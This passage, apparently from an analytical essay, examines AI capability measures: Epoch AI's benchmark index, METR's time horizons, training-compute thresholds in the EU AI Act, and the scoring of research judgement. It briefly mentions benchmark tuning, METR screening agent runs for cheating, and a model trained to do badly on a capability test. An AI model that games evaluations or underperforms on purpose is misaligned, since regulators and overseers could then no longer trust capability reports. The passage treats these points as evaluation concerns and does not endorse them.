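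The benchmarks in the index vary in quality. Of eight that Epoch AI had recently reviewed, Mantell and Stewart list one as verified, three as flawed, and four as having too little information to judge. Some scores also come from developers, who may report only the flattering ones. Epoch AI counters this by running its own tests and collecting independent results, but it warns that developers can tune a model to particular benchmarks. There is some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far those models trail the leading closed ones.

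This matters mainly because the ECI summarizes 41 benchmarks, but the label "general capability" encourages people to read it as a guess about everything else too.

### The defence: scores rise together

The guess is good if models that do well on the benchmarks also do well at what the benchmarks leave out. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

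The previous section showed that a guess based on a correlated skill leaves a fraction 1 − r² of the variance unexplained. Treating 0.68 as an ordinary correlation, one benchmark leaves 54% of the variance in a benchmark from another category unexplained. The whole index does better because it averages out much of the noise in single tests. Its median correlation with the individual benchmarks is 0.90, which leaves 19% unexplained, but the correlations range from 0.46 to 0.96, and the lowest leaves 79% unexplained. These figures overstate how well the index predicts, because it is built partly from the benchmarks it is being compared with, and its correlation with a capability that nobody has scored is unknown.

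Time also inflates the correlations. Suppose two skills are unrelated, but developers improve both every year. If release date accounts for 73% of the variance in each skill, the two will correlate at 0.73 across all models and at zero among models released on the same day. Epoch AI acknowledges that models released far apart in time will rank similarly on almost any benchmark. So the correlations are decent evidence that a 2026 model beats a 2023 model at an untested task, but much weaker evidence about which of two 2026 models is better at it.

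Principal component analysis is another way to view the same pattern. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of what remains. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham applied it to the data behind the index. The first component captured about half the variance. Its heaviest weights were all positive and fairly even, from 0.19 to 0.30, which is what a general ability would produce. Burnham had to estimate missing scores from the five most similar models, which may have strengthened any existing pattern.

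The common factor may be weakening. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tracked four benchmarks of knowledge, maths and programming. The first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those released after the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But the later figure rests on only four models, which can differ along at most three independent directions, so even random scores would give the first component at least a third of the variance.

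### Claudiness, and what lies behind the common factor

Burnham's second component was only borderline significant. It gave positive weights to benchmarks on which models act as agents, for instance by operating a computer, and negative weights to tests of vision and to the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five models that scored highest on this component, which Burnham called "Claudiness", were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's.

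He then asked why one dimension captures so much, and described two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities that each need their own work, and they rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve them all.

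An index can leave out research judgement and still track it if the common factor is deep, because research judgement will then rise with everything else. If the factor is contingent, research judgement will rise only when developers work on it, so the index may miss changes in it.

Burnham took Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced maths. He gave more weight to the large sums that developers spend on specialised training data, although that spending could also produce skills that carry over to other tasks. A direct test would be to find an unusual benchmark that no model had trained for and see whether it follows the common factor. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't tell which benchmarks are unusual.

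*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* points to a more mundane cause, since the dominant factor among the openly available models it analyses appears to stand in for model size. When size has its own term in the equations, the dominant factor disappears and the fit improves. Making a model larger improves many skills at once, so an index can fairly safely leave out skills that can't be scored while progress comes from size. Leaving them out is less safe when progress comes from training on particular kinds of task, as much of it has since 2024.

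Splitting an index by skill can already change which model comes first. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra scored 170 on maths benchmarks alone, but on software engineering it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. A company buying a model to write software would have done better to use the software engineering scores than the overall ranking.

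### Four abilities instead of one

The formula implies that a test-taker with a higher C than another has a higher expected score on every benchmark. This does not hold between people and AI models. Most people get nearly everything right on ARC-AGI and do little better than chance on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, while many models show the reverse, so no single ordering of people and models fits both benchmarks.

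A version of the index from August 2026 allows for this by giving each test-taker four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄:

score = g + (1 − g)σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

Here g is the score from guessing, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and the weights a₁ to a₄ measure how much the benchmark draws on each ability. The test-takers include nine tiers of people, from the average human to committees of experts. Abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long agentic tasks, and older question-answering tests each define one of the four axes.

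In cross-validation, this version predicts left-out scores far better than the one-ability version does. It also changes the comparison with people:

- On science, the leading models are above every human tier. This mostly reflects how much they can recall across a whole field, since a human expert knows only a small part of it.
- On abstract puzzles, they are probably ahead of average humans and still behind experts.
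- On agentic tasks, they had roughly caught up with a skilled generalist by the end of August 2026.
- The older question-answering tests say nothing useful about current models, because nobody has run them on the latest ones.

An overall ECI of 160 or 170 shows none of this. The more detailed fit needs extra assumptions, though. Only 6% of the pairings of test-taker and benchmark have scores, and without further assumptions repeated runs find different axes. The fit becomes stable only with a rule that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and a mild preference for each new release in a model family being better than the last. Even then, four runs out of ten place the human tiers differently, and in those runs the leading models are still worse than average humans at abstract puzzles.

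The formula also adds up the four abilities within each benchmark, so a high enough score on one can fully make up for a low score on another. An alternative model, in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, did not converge on this data. Nobody can yet tell from these scores whether great knowledge makes up for poor judgement in research.

### Does the index measure distance, or only order?

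Epoch AI says the ECI scale is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as "impressive" as a rise from 140 to 150. It calls absolute values meaningless, but treats a change in the slope of the trend as a sign of faster or slower progress. It also says that other things people care about need not rise linearly with ECI. When the index began, for example, a 5-point gain went with a rough doubling in the length of tasks models could complete.

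Critics accept that the index ranks models sensibly, but deny that it measures the size of the gaps between them. IQ has the same problem, since nobody can show that the difference in intelligence between 85 and 100 is the same as the difference between 130 and 145.

A change of scale shows why. We can define a number K that equals 1 at an ECI of 100 and doubles with every 5 ECI points. The formula can be rewritten in terms of K so that it predicts the same score for every model on every benchmark. The steps from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150 are equal in ECI, but in K the first goes from 1 to 4 and the second from 256 to 1,024, which makes the second step 256 times as large. No benchmark result could be evidence for one scale over the other, because both fit all results equally well.

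Epoch AI's claim that the steps are equal therefore rests on a convention, under which a given ECI gain multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor wherever the model starts. This is a reasonable way to count progress on benchmarks. But going from 1% to 2% on open research problems may matter far more than going from 50% to 67% on routine ones, although both roughly double the odds.

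Claims about a sudden change of pace depend less on the choice of scale than claims about distance do. Suppose the index rises by 6 points a year until some date and by 14 afterwards. Any smooth change of scale multiplies the rates just before and just after the break by the same factor, so their ratio stays at 14 to 6. But a suitable change of scale can turn a gradual acceleration into a straight line, so claims about gradual acceleration still depend on the scale.

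### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI first reported that the best ECI score had risen by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, but warned about the quality of data from before 2023. In a later analysis, it separated models by type and found increases of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models, which first appeared in September 2024.

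The critics' rival explanation is that the mix of tests behind the index changed at about the same time as the models. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 on, mostly in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strong. The slopes of these newer benchmarks are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones.

The two-benchmark fit above shows that the mix can shift without anyone deciding to change it, as weight moves to the benchmarks that still separate the best models. For a model near 148, ten more percentage points on OTIS Mock AIME raise the fitted capability by about 1.8 points, and ten more on FrontierMath raise it by 1.3. For a model at 155, which already scores close to the maximum on OTIS, the same gains raise it by 0.5 and 2.2 points.

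Now suppose that reasoning has always improved by 20 points a year and all other skills by 5. If reasoning makes up 20% of the effective mix, the index rises by 8 points a year. If new benchmarks raise its share to 60%, the index rises by 14 points a year, nearly twice as fast, even though neither reasoning nor the other skills are improving any faster than before.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides some evidence against this explanation. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each predicted later results. Progress accelerated on the ECI, on an index built only from maths questions, and in the length of task that models can complete. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. Several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well,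 so the data don't establish that the change was sudden.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this is because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. It also notes that WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The critics can point out that WeirdML is a single benchmark, so its mix of tests never changed. They can also question the supporting measures. The maths index has only one component from before 2024, and that component has a shallower slope than the others. The task-length measure combines several sets of tasks, so it too may have a break where one set gives way to another.

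Comparing companies helps more. The blogger nostalgebraist observed in November 2026 (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*) that the 2024 break appears in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's. Each company's pace roughly doubled once, and Anthropic's break, which came in late 2025, is visible in both the public ECI and the company's internal version.

Both companies' models are on the same scale, so a fault in the scale alone should have bent both lines at about the same time. The different dates suggest that the models changed, probably when each company took up large-scale training for reasoning. But a scale weighted towards reasoning tests would still have exaggerated the change across all skills. There is good evidence that progress sped up on maths and programming benchmarks, but not that general capability began improving twice as fast. Epoch AI similarly notes that the measures showing faster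 progress are concentrated in areas where a computer can check the answers.

Claude Fable 5.2 has reopened the question by scoring 174, when extending the 14-point trend from GPT-5 gives about 168 for November 2026. Bogaart and colleagues mention AI's contribution to AI research as a possible cause of faster progress, but stress that this is one data point. In simulated data, Epoch AI could reliably detect a doubling of pace within two to three months. The simulation shows how soon a change would appear in the index, but not whether the models or the mix of tests had caused it.

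### Weights chosen by hand

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, now in its fifth version, is a weighted average of benchmark scores, which makes it a formative index. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, chooses the benchmarks and decides how much each counts.

A weighted average is easier to check than the ECI, because a reader who thinks coding counts for too much can change one weight and recalculate. The ECI's weights come from the fit and vary with the level of capability. People's choices still affect the ECI, but less visibly, through which benchmarks they have built.

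The drawback of fixed weights is that the index keeps counting tests that no longer distinguish between models. With the slopes and difficulties from the fit above, the plain average of OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath rises by 52 percentage points as ECI goes from 130 to 150. The next 20 ECI points add 40, and the 20 after that add only 4, because scores on both tests are already near the maximum. The makers of such an index have to replace its benchmarks periodically, and scores from before and after a replacement are not directly comparable. The ECI avoids this break on the assumption that old and new benchmarks measure the same ability.

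Research judgement has a weight of zero both in indices with hand-chosen weights and in the ECI, which fits a slope to each benchmark. A critic of a hand-weighted index can at least ask for a different weight. To include judgement in the ECI, someone would first have to build a benchmark for it, and if scores on that benchmark did not rise and fall with scores on the others, its fitted slope would be shallow and it would have little effect on the index.

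## How well do task length and training compute stand in for capability?

An index that leaves out research judgement depends on the skills it does measure rising along with that judgement. Another approach is to measure a single quantity that should rise with overall capability. Forecasters often use the length of the tasks an AI system can finish, and legislators use the amount of computation used to train it.

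### How METR measures a time horizon

The usual measure of task length is the time horizon, which comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) by METR, a research non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

To measure task length, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on tasks such as writing a function or training a classifier. It generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI and asks them to work quickly. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. *On the estimation and validity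 of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the typical number of attempts at about four per task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate.

The AI then works through the same tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff launch six independent runs of each task, a program scores the results, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures:

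ln(p / (1 − p)) = β(log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, p is the model's chance of success, and β sets how fast p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon.

If the fit gives an h of two hours and a β of 0.6, an eight-hour task is two doublings longer than h, so the right-hand side is −1.2 and the chance of success is 23%. An 80% chance requires a right-hand side of 1.39, which means halving the task length from two hours about 2.3 times, to 24 minutes.

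The 80% horizon depends heavily on the shape of the curve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares METR's curve with one in which success decays exponentially with task length, as it would if the AI had the same chance of going wrong in every minute of work. If both curves had a 50% horizon of two hours, the exponential one would put the 80% horizon at 39 minutes. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) warns that the 80% horizon is not a fully independent estimate. Because the curve has only two adjustable parameters, better results on long tasks can flatten it and lower the 80% horizon, even if the model is as good at short tasks as before.

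A two-hour horizon means that an AI is expected to succeed on about half of the tasks that take people two hours, though its chances can vary widely from task to task. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human time therefore leaves much of a task's difficulty unexplained.

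### Why human time?

METR wanted a unit that means something outside the test. Few people know what 60% on a coding benchmark amounts to, but most have some idea of what an engineer does in an hour. METR had also noticed that AI agents seemed to have more trouble stringing together long sequences of actions than with any single step. It therefore uses task length as a proxy for the ability to complete work autonomously. For the same reason, METR excludes work that is easy to split up. It counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

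METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. METR rates each task on sixteen "messiness" factors, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports a mean score of 3.2, with no task above 8. The people METR times are also new to each task, so METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who knew the project would probably need less time. In follow-up work, METR found that AI performance drops substantially when the scoring covers the whole result rather than only what a program can check.

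The time horizon is a good proxy for autonomous work only if progress on tidy tasks carries over to messy ones. METR has found similar exponential trends in other domains, though at very different levels. A critic quoted in Transformer replies that those other measures have many of the same flaws, since annotators guessed many of the human times and AI companies train heavily for all of the benchmarks. If the measures share these flaws, their agreement is only weak evidence for the trend.

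### The horizon in 2026

In January METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives horizons for the same models on both versions:

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Confidence interval, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 |
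| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 |

Because estimated horizons fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and accepts a slight change in what it is estimating in exchange for a better suite. To that extent, the horizon behaves like a formative index, in which changing the components changes what is being measured.

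The suite also began to run out of hard tasks. It had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. Modelling choices also matter more in this range. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less. By May, METR was labelling all measurements above 16 hours unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities.

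METR published a new version of its time horizon measure on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the main caveat in the rest of its title, which adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The paper also reports a METR capability index, MCI, alongside the horizon. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite, TH2, adds more open-ended work and tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones. Models still did worse where the work called for judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about one working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly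 every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold in a year.

A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days. On the January suite, METR had found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024, so the estimate depends on the starting year as well as on the tasks.

### Does human time track difficulty?

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's public data, which cover 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a spline, a curve that could bend to fit the data but never slope downwards. In one version they also used item response theory to estimate each task's difficulty. They fitted the curves on four-fifths of the task families and predicted results on the remaining fifth,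 repeating this until every family had been left out once. Both versions predicted better than the straight line on all 12 scores they used. For most individual AIs, though, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

A 30-minute task in METR's suite is barely harder for an AI than a 2-minute one, whereas difficulty rises fairly steadily with length outside that range. An AI whose horizon rises from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold step.

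This mostly affects estimates for older AIs. The biggest changes are for those of the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, while the straight line and the spline nearly coincide for the strongest AIs in the data. But nobody knows the shape of the curve for much longer tasks. If it has another flat stretch somewhere beyond 30 hours, a small improvement could greatly increase the horizon, and if it has a steep stretch, real progress could barely change it.

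Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the AIs' estimated abilities without converting them into time. After a simple rescaling, those abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of general skill at its tasks, even if expressing that skill in hours is somewhat misleading. It would then be more useful for tracking whether models keep improving than for deciding whether to give an AI a 12-hour job.

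They took the human times themselves as given. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, examined those instead. METR treats each task's length as exact, even when it comes from a few attempts or from a guess. The reanalysis carried the uncertainty in these times through to the final results:

- The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation.
- The confidence intervals of the horizons widened by 14%.
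- Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its average, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The first and last of these results are compatible because the trend depends on the ratios between models' horizons. If the people METR timed were all 2.3 times faster than typical engineers, every horizon would be 2.3 times too short, but the number of doublings between any two models would stay the same. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 equals about four months of progress.

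The trend could still be distorted if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test. Suppose the people who did the one-hour tasks worked at average speed, but those who did the 16-hour tasks were twice as fast as average. A model whose horizon rose from 1 to 16 hours by METR's measure would then have gone from 1 to 32 hours in an average engineer's time. That is five doublings instead of four, so the true doubling time would be 20% shorter than the published one.

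### Different tasks, different horizons

The kind of task makes a bigger difference than any of these errors. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates the 50% horizon on software projects that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. It puts that horizon at between a month and several years at the start of March 2026. This is around 20 times the horizon on METR's suite, and the post calls a factor well above 100 plausible. Its author had previously expected a factor of about four.

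The proposed explanation is that the AI can write tests and then revise its program until they pass. If it makes a bad decision, a test fails and the AI can go back and fix the mistake. In two large software projects, the AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work from guidance that took an hour or two to write. On an AI research task that started from something already well optimised, it made progress worth between a few days and a little over a week. It was poor at finding ideas and choosing which to pursue.

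The factor of 20 is an informed guess based on demonstrations like these. Nobody timed people on the same projects, and METR's own horizon estimates were very uncertain by then. But the gap would still be large if the guess were off by a factor of two or three.

Horizons seem to be shorter on ordinary work inside AI companies than on METR's suite. Redwood Research puts the horizon on randomly chosen internal tasks at a half or a third of METR's figure. Combined with the factor of 20 in the other direction, this means one model's horizon can differ by a factor of 40 to 60 depending on which software tasks count. At a doubling every 3.6 months, that is about 20 months of progress, compared with four months for the error in human times.

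Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a much wider gap. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from the ECI are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data on its internal research tasks, and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Because these horizons are extrapolated, and the 80% point is the less secure one, some of the gap probably comes from the extrapolation rather than from METR's tasks.

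The more important disagreement is over whether the gap is stable. Redwood Research wrote in the spring that the gap between METR's suite and internal company tasks did not seem to be growing rapidly. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations. A constant gap would not change the doubling time, but if the gap is widening, METR's trend line is too steep for the work it stands in for.

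### Where the exponential comes from

Even if a perfect task suite were timed on a thousand typical engineers, the horizon might still grow exponentially, mainly because harder tasks take people disproportionately longer. Suppose each extra unit of difficulty doubles the time a person needs, and AI models gain 3.3 units of ability every year. Their ability would rise in a straight line, but their horizon would grow about tenfold a year.

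Some critics think this is roughly what METR's chart shows. They point out that a model's horizon is close to an exponential function of its total score on METR's suite, so a steady rise in the score appears as an exponential rise in hours. Nguyen and Fithian found a near-perfect match between ability and the logarithm of the horizon, which is consistent with this. The critics also argue that hours give strange results as a measure of ability. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12 hours. Measured this way, the gain of about 400 minutes is larger than all the progress AI had made up to Opus 4.5.

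The reply is that employers pay for hours, and hours were never meant as units of intelligence. If an AI can do an eight-hour job, it saves eight hours of wages, whether or not the job is eight times as difficult as a one-hour job. On this view, exponential growth in hours is economically real even if the ability behind it grows linearly.

This is a good answer for a single task, but for labour as a whole it also matters how much work comes in tasks of each length. Suppose half of all working hours go into tasks longer than two hours, and this share halves each time that length quadruples. Raising the horizon from 2 to 8 hours would then bring another 25% of working hours within reach, while raising it from 8 to 32 hours, a step four times as large, would add only 12.5%. A claim about how much labour AI can replace therefore needs a survey of how people spend their working time, which METR's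 suite doesn't provide.

The growth also may not stay exponential. Moss's *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026) reports that four statistical models fit METR's results about equally well but give very different forecasts.

### Training compute as a legal proxy

Legislators need a different proxy that tells a company whether a law applies to it. Several have chosen training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb estimates this as six times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. A model with 300 billion parameters and 6 trillion tokens of training text thus needs about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

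That would put it just above the compute threshold in the European Union's AI Act of 2024. The Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, regulators presume that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, and report serious incidents. It can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its benchmark results or its number of users. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

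The preamble to the EU Act describes training compute as one of the relevant approximations of capability at the time the law took effect. Compute is also a convenient measure. Developers know the approximate figure before training starts, because they have to reserve and pay for the computers, so they can prepare for their duties in advance. A company could train a model to do badly on a capability test, but it can't reduce the compute that a finished training run used. The threshold also spares most small firms and universities, which could not afford to cross it. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, which agrees with the earlier finding that the main factor in the scores of open models seems to be a proxy for their size.

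Progress in training methods weakens the link between training compute and capability. Suppose better algorithms and data cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third every year. A developer in 2026 could then match a 2024 model that took 10²⁵ operations by using only 1.1 × 10²⁴, about a ninth of the 10²⁵ threshold. The largest training runs would probably also have grown over those two years, so a new model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations could be far behind the leaders and still be subject to the presumption.

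The law's purpose determines which of these errors matters more. If the law targets the most advanced models of the day, as the definition of high-impact capabilities suggests, a fixed threshold will cover too many models as training runs grow. If it targets any model that could do serious harm, the threshold will cover too few as methods improve. The Commission can amend the threshold in response to better algorithms and hardware. But raising it would reduce the first error and worsen the second, and lowering it would do the opposite, so the Commission has to decide which models the law targets in order to set the threshold.

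The threshold also leaves out inference compute, the computation a model uses when it runs, even though users can get more out of the same model by using more of it. Redwood Research's long software projects relied on inference compute, because the AI kept writing tests, running them and revising its work. The estimated horizon of a month or more assumed a budget for computation and experiments about as large as the cost of human workers doing the same job. Someone who asks the same model for a single quick answer gets nothing comparable, yet the training compute is identical. The preamble to the Act counts computation that a developer uses before release to fine-tune the model or generate synthetic training data, but not the computation that users add afterwards.

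A legal threshold set in hours of task length would be closer than a training compute threshold to what worries regulators about autonomous AI, and it could take inference compute into account. But METR needs a working model and at least one to two weeks to measure a horizon, and the result may be too imprecise to show whether the model is over the threshold. If a law had set the threshold at 24 hours, the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 would have let the company argue that the model was under it and the regulator argue that it was over. By contrast, the company's own records would show whether training had passed 10²⁵ operations.

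## Can judgement and learning on the job be scored?

Task length and training compute are proxies for abilities that are harder to observe. Two examples are judgement, such as deciding which experiment is worth running, and the ability to get better at a job by doing it. Researchers can also try to measure these abilities directly and accept that the measurements will be poor.

The newsletter Understanding AI points out that METR's time-horizon tasks, like those in most benchmarks, are well defined, self-contained and easily verified. A program can test whether software works, but people have to grade a research plan, and they disagree, sometimes because they want different things from it. Their time is also expensive, so samples stay small.

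The outcome of a judgement would be a better guide to its quality than any grader, but it comes late. It may take two years to learn whether a research direction was a good one, and by then developers will have replaced the model that suggested it. Usually nobody finds out how the rejected directions would have turned out.

Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) describes two ways to score work that has no answer key. The Remote Labor Index takes real projects from freelancing platforms and has people grade the AI's work against a human's. Andon Café is a real café that an AI agent owns and runs. Its takings can be measured without a grader, but it is only one café, and a wet summer could distort the result.

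### Can an AI design a useful evaluation?

METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also says newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

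These two findings look contradictory, most likely because the bar is a minimum standard of quality, while a useful evaluation is one that METR would want to run. If so, models went from failing to barely passing within a year, but still produced nothing that METR could use.

A count of zero useful designs is stronger evidence when the model has made more attempts. A model whose designs are useful a quarter of the time would still produce no useful designs in ten attempts about 6% of the time. With 30 attempts that would almost never happen, but a model with a one-in-ten success rate would still produce none 4% of the time.

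Some of the improvement over the year could come from raters growing more generous, as the panel did in the earlier example. METR can check for this by mixing some of last year's designs, unlabelled, into the new batch.

In the summer, METR found that Claude Mythos 5 showed weak judgement on an open-ended research task, choosing poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used the Sunlight task, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report. METR (2026) later evaluated Mythos 5.2 and called it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. METR was uncertain whether Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but thought it unlikely.

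### Scoring philosophical arguments

In another of the November tasks, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The task probably uses Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a dataset METR (2026) used to test Opus 5.5 in September.

Some questions, such as whether people have free will, have no answer key and no agreed method for finding the answer. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) is based on the idea that people who disagree about such a question may still agree on whether a particular objection is a good one.

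Each item in LMCA consists of a text defending a position and a critique of it. A person rates the critique from 0 to 1 on its overall quality and on six narrower points:

- centrality, or how much the position depends on what the critique attacks
- strength, or how successful the attack is
- correctness
- clarity
- dead weight, or how much of the critique is beside the point
- whether it sticks to a single issue

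The model rates the same critique. Its error is a weighted sum of the gaps between the two sets of ratings:

error = 0.5 |overall| + 0.2 |centrality × strength| + 0.1 |clarity| + 0.1 |correctness| + 0.05 |dead weight| + 0.05 |single issue|

Each pair of bars stands for the size of the gap. If the person rates the clarity below 0.5, only the gaps in clarity and overall quality count, each with a weight of one half.

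One position in the dataset is an attempted derivation of an "ought" from an "is". Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all her beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a bad objection, because the premise only reports what she believes. Emery Cooper, the main rater, gave the critique 0 overall, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. Under the formula, the model's error is 0.73. Two other human raters had errors of 0.02 and 0.045 against Cooper's ratings.

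People seldom agree that closely. The dataset has 951 critiques and 1,458 ratings from six people, and Cooper made 946 of the ratings. The table compares three of the other raters with GPT-5, the best model in the 2025 tests. All errors are measured against Cooper's first ratings.

| Human rater | Critiques | Human's error | GPT-5's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
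| Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

GPT-5 did worse than all three, and in two cases the gap was larger than the margins of error. But the table measures agreement with Cooper, and these three built the dataset with her. Some of their lead over GPT-5 may come from shared habits, such as how much detail they expect before they count a position as refuted. A philosopher from outside the group might also have agreed with Cooper less often than they did.

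### How much does disagreement between raters limit a score?

Cooper and colleagues tested their own reliability on 52 critiques. Four people rated all of them and two more rated some. The raters then met for seven to eight hours to discuss their differences, with instructions not to change a rating merely because others disagreed.

Most of the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less, but three stayed large. In one, the raters found each other's interpretations implausible. The second was about how compelling an intuition was, and the third was about whether the position had already allowed for the objection. More ratings would not settle disagreements like these, which are partly about what makes a critique good.

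If the average of the final ratings is the truth, a perfect judge would still have an error of about 0.126 against Cooper's first ratings. That is about 60% of GPT-5's error against the same ratings, which was 0.206.

A model could get an error below 0.126 only by reproducing some of Cooper's mistakes, so its score would improve as its judgement got worse. After Cooper double-checked her ratings, the perfect judge's error fell to 0.079, which leaves more room to measure real improvement. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) used a version of LMCA with 763 critiques and compared models with a single reference rater, so its scores have the same kind of limit.

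Raters also limit comparisons between models. Suppose two models each write n research proposals, and R raters mark every proposal out of 100. Proposals by the same model vary in quality with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the random error in a single mark has a standard deviation of 20. Each rater also leans towards one model's style of writing, by an amount with a standard deviation of 10. The variance of the measured gap between the models is then

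2(15² + 20²/R)/n + 10²/R

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of this:

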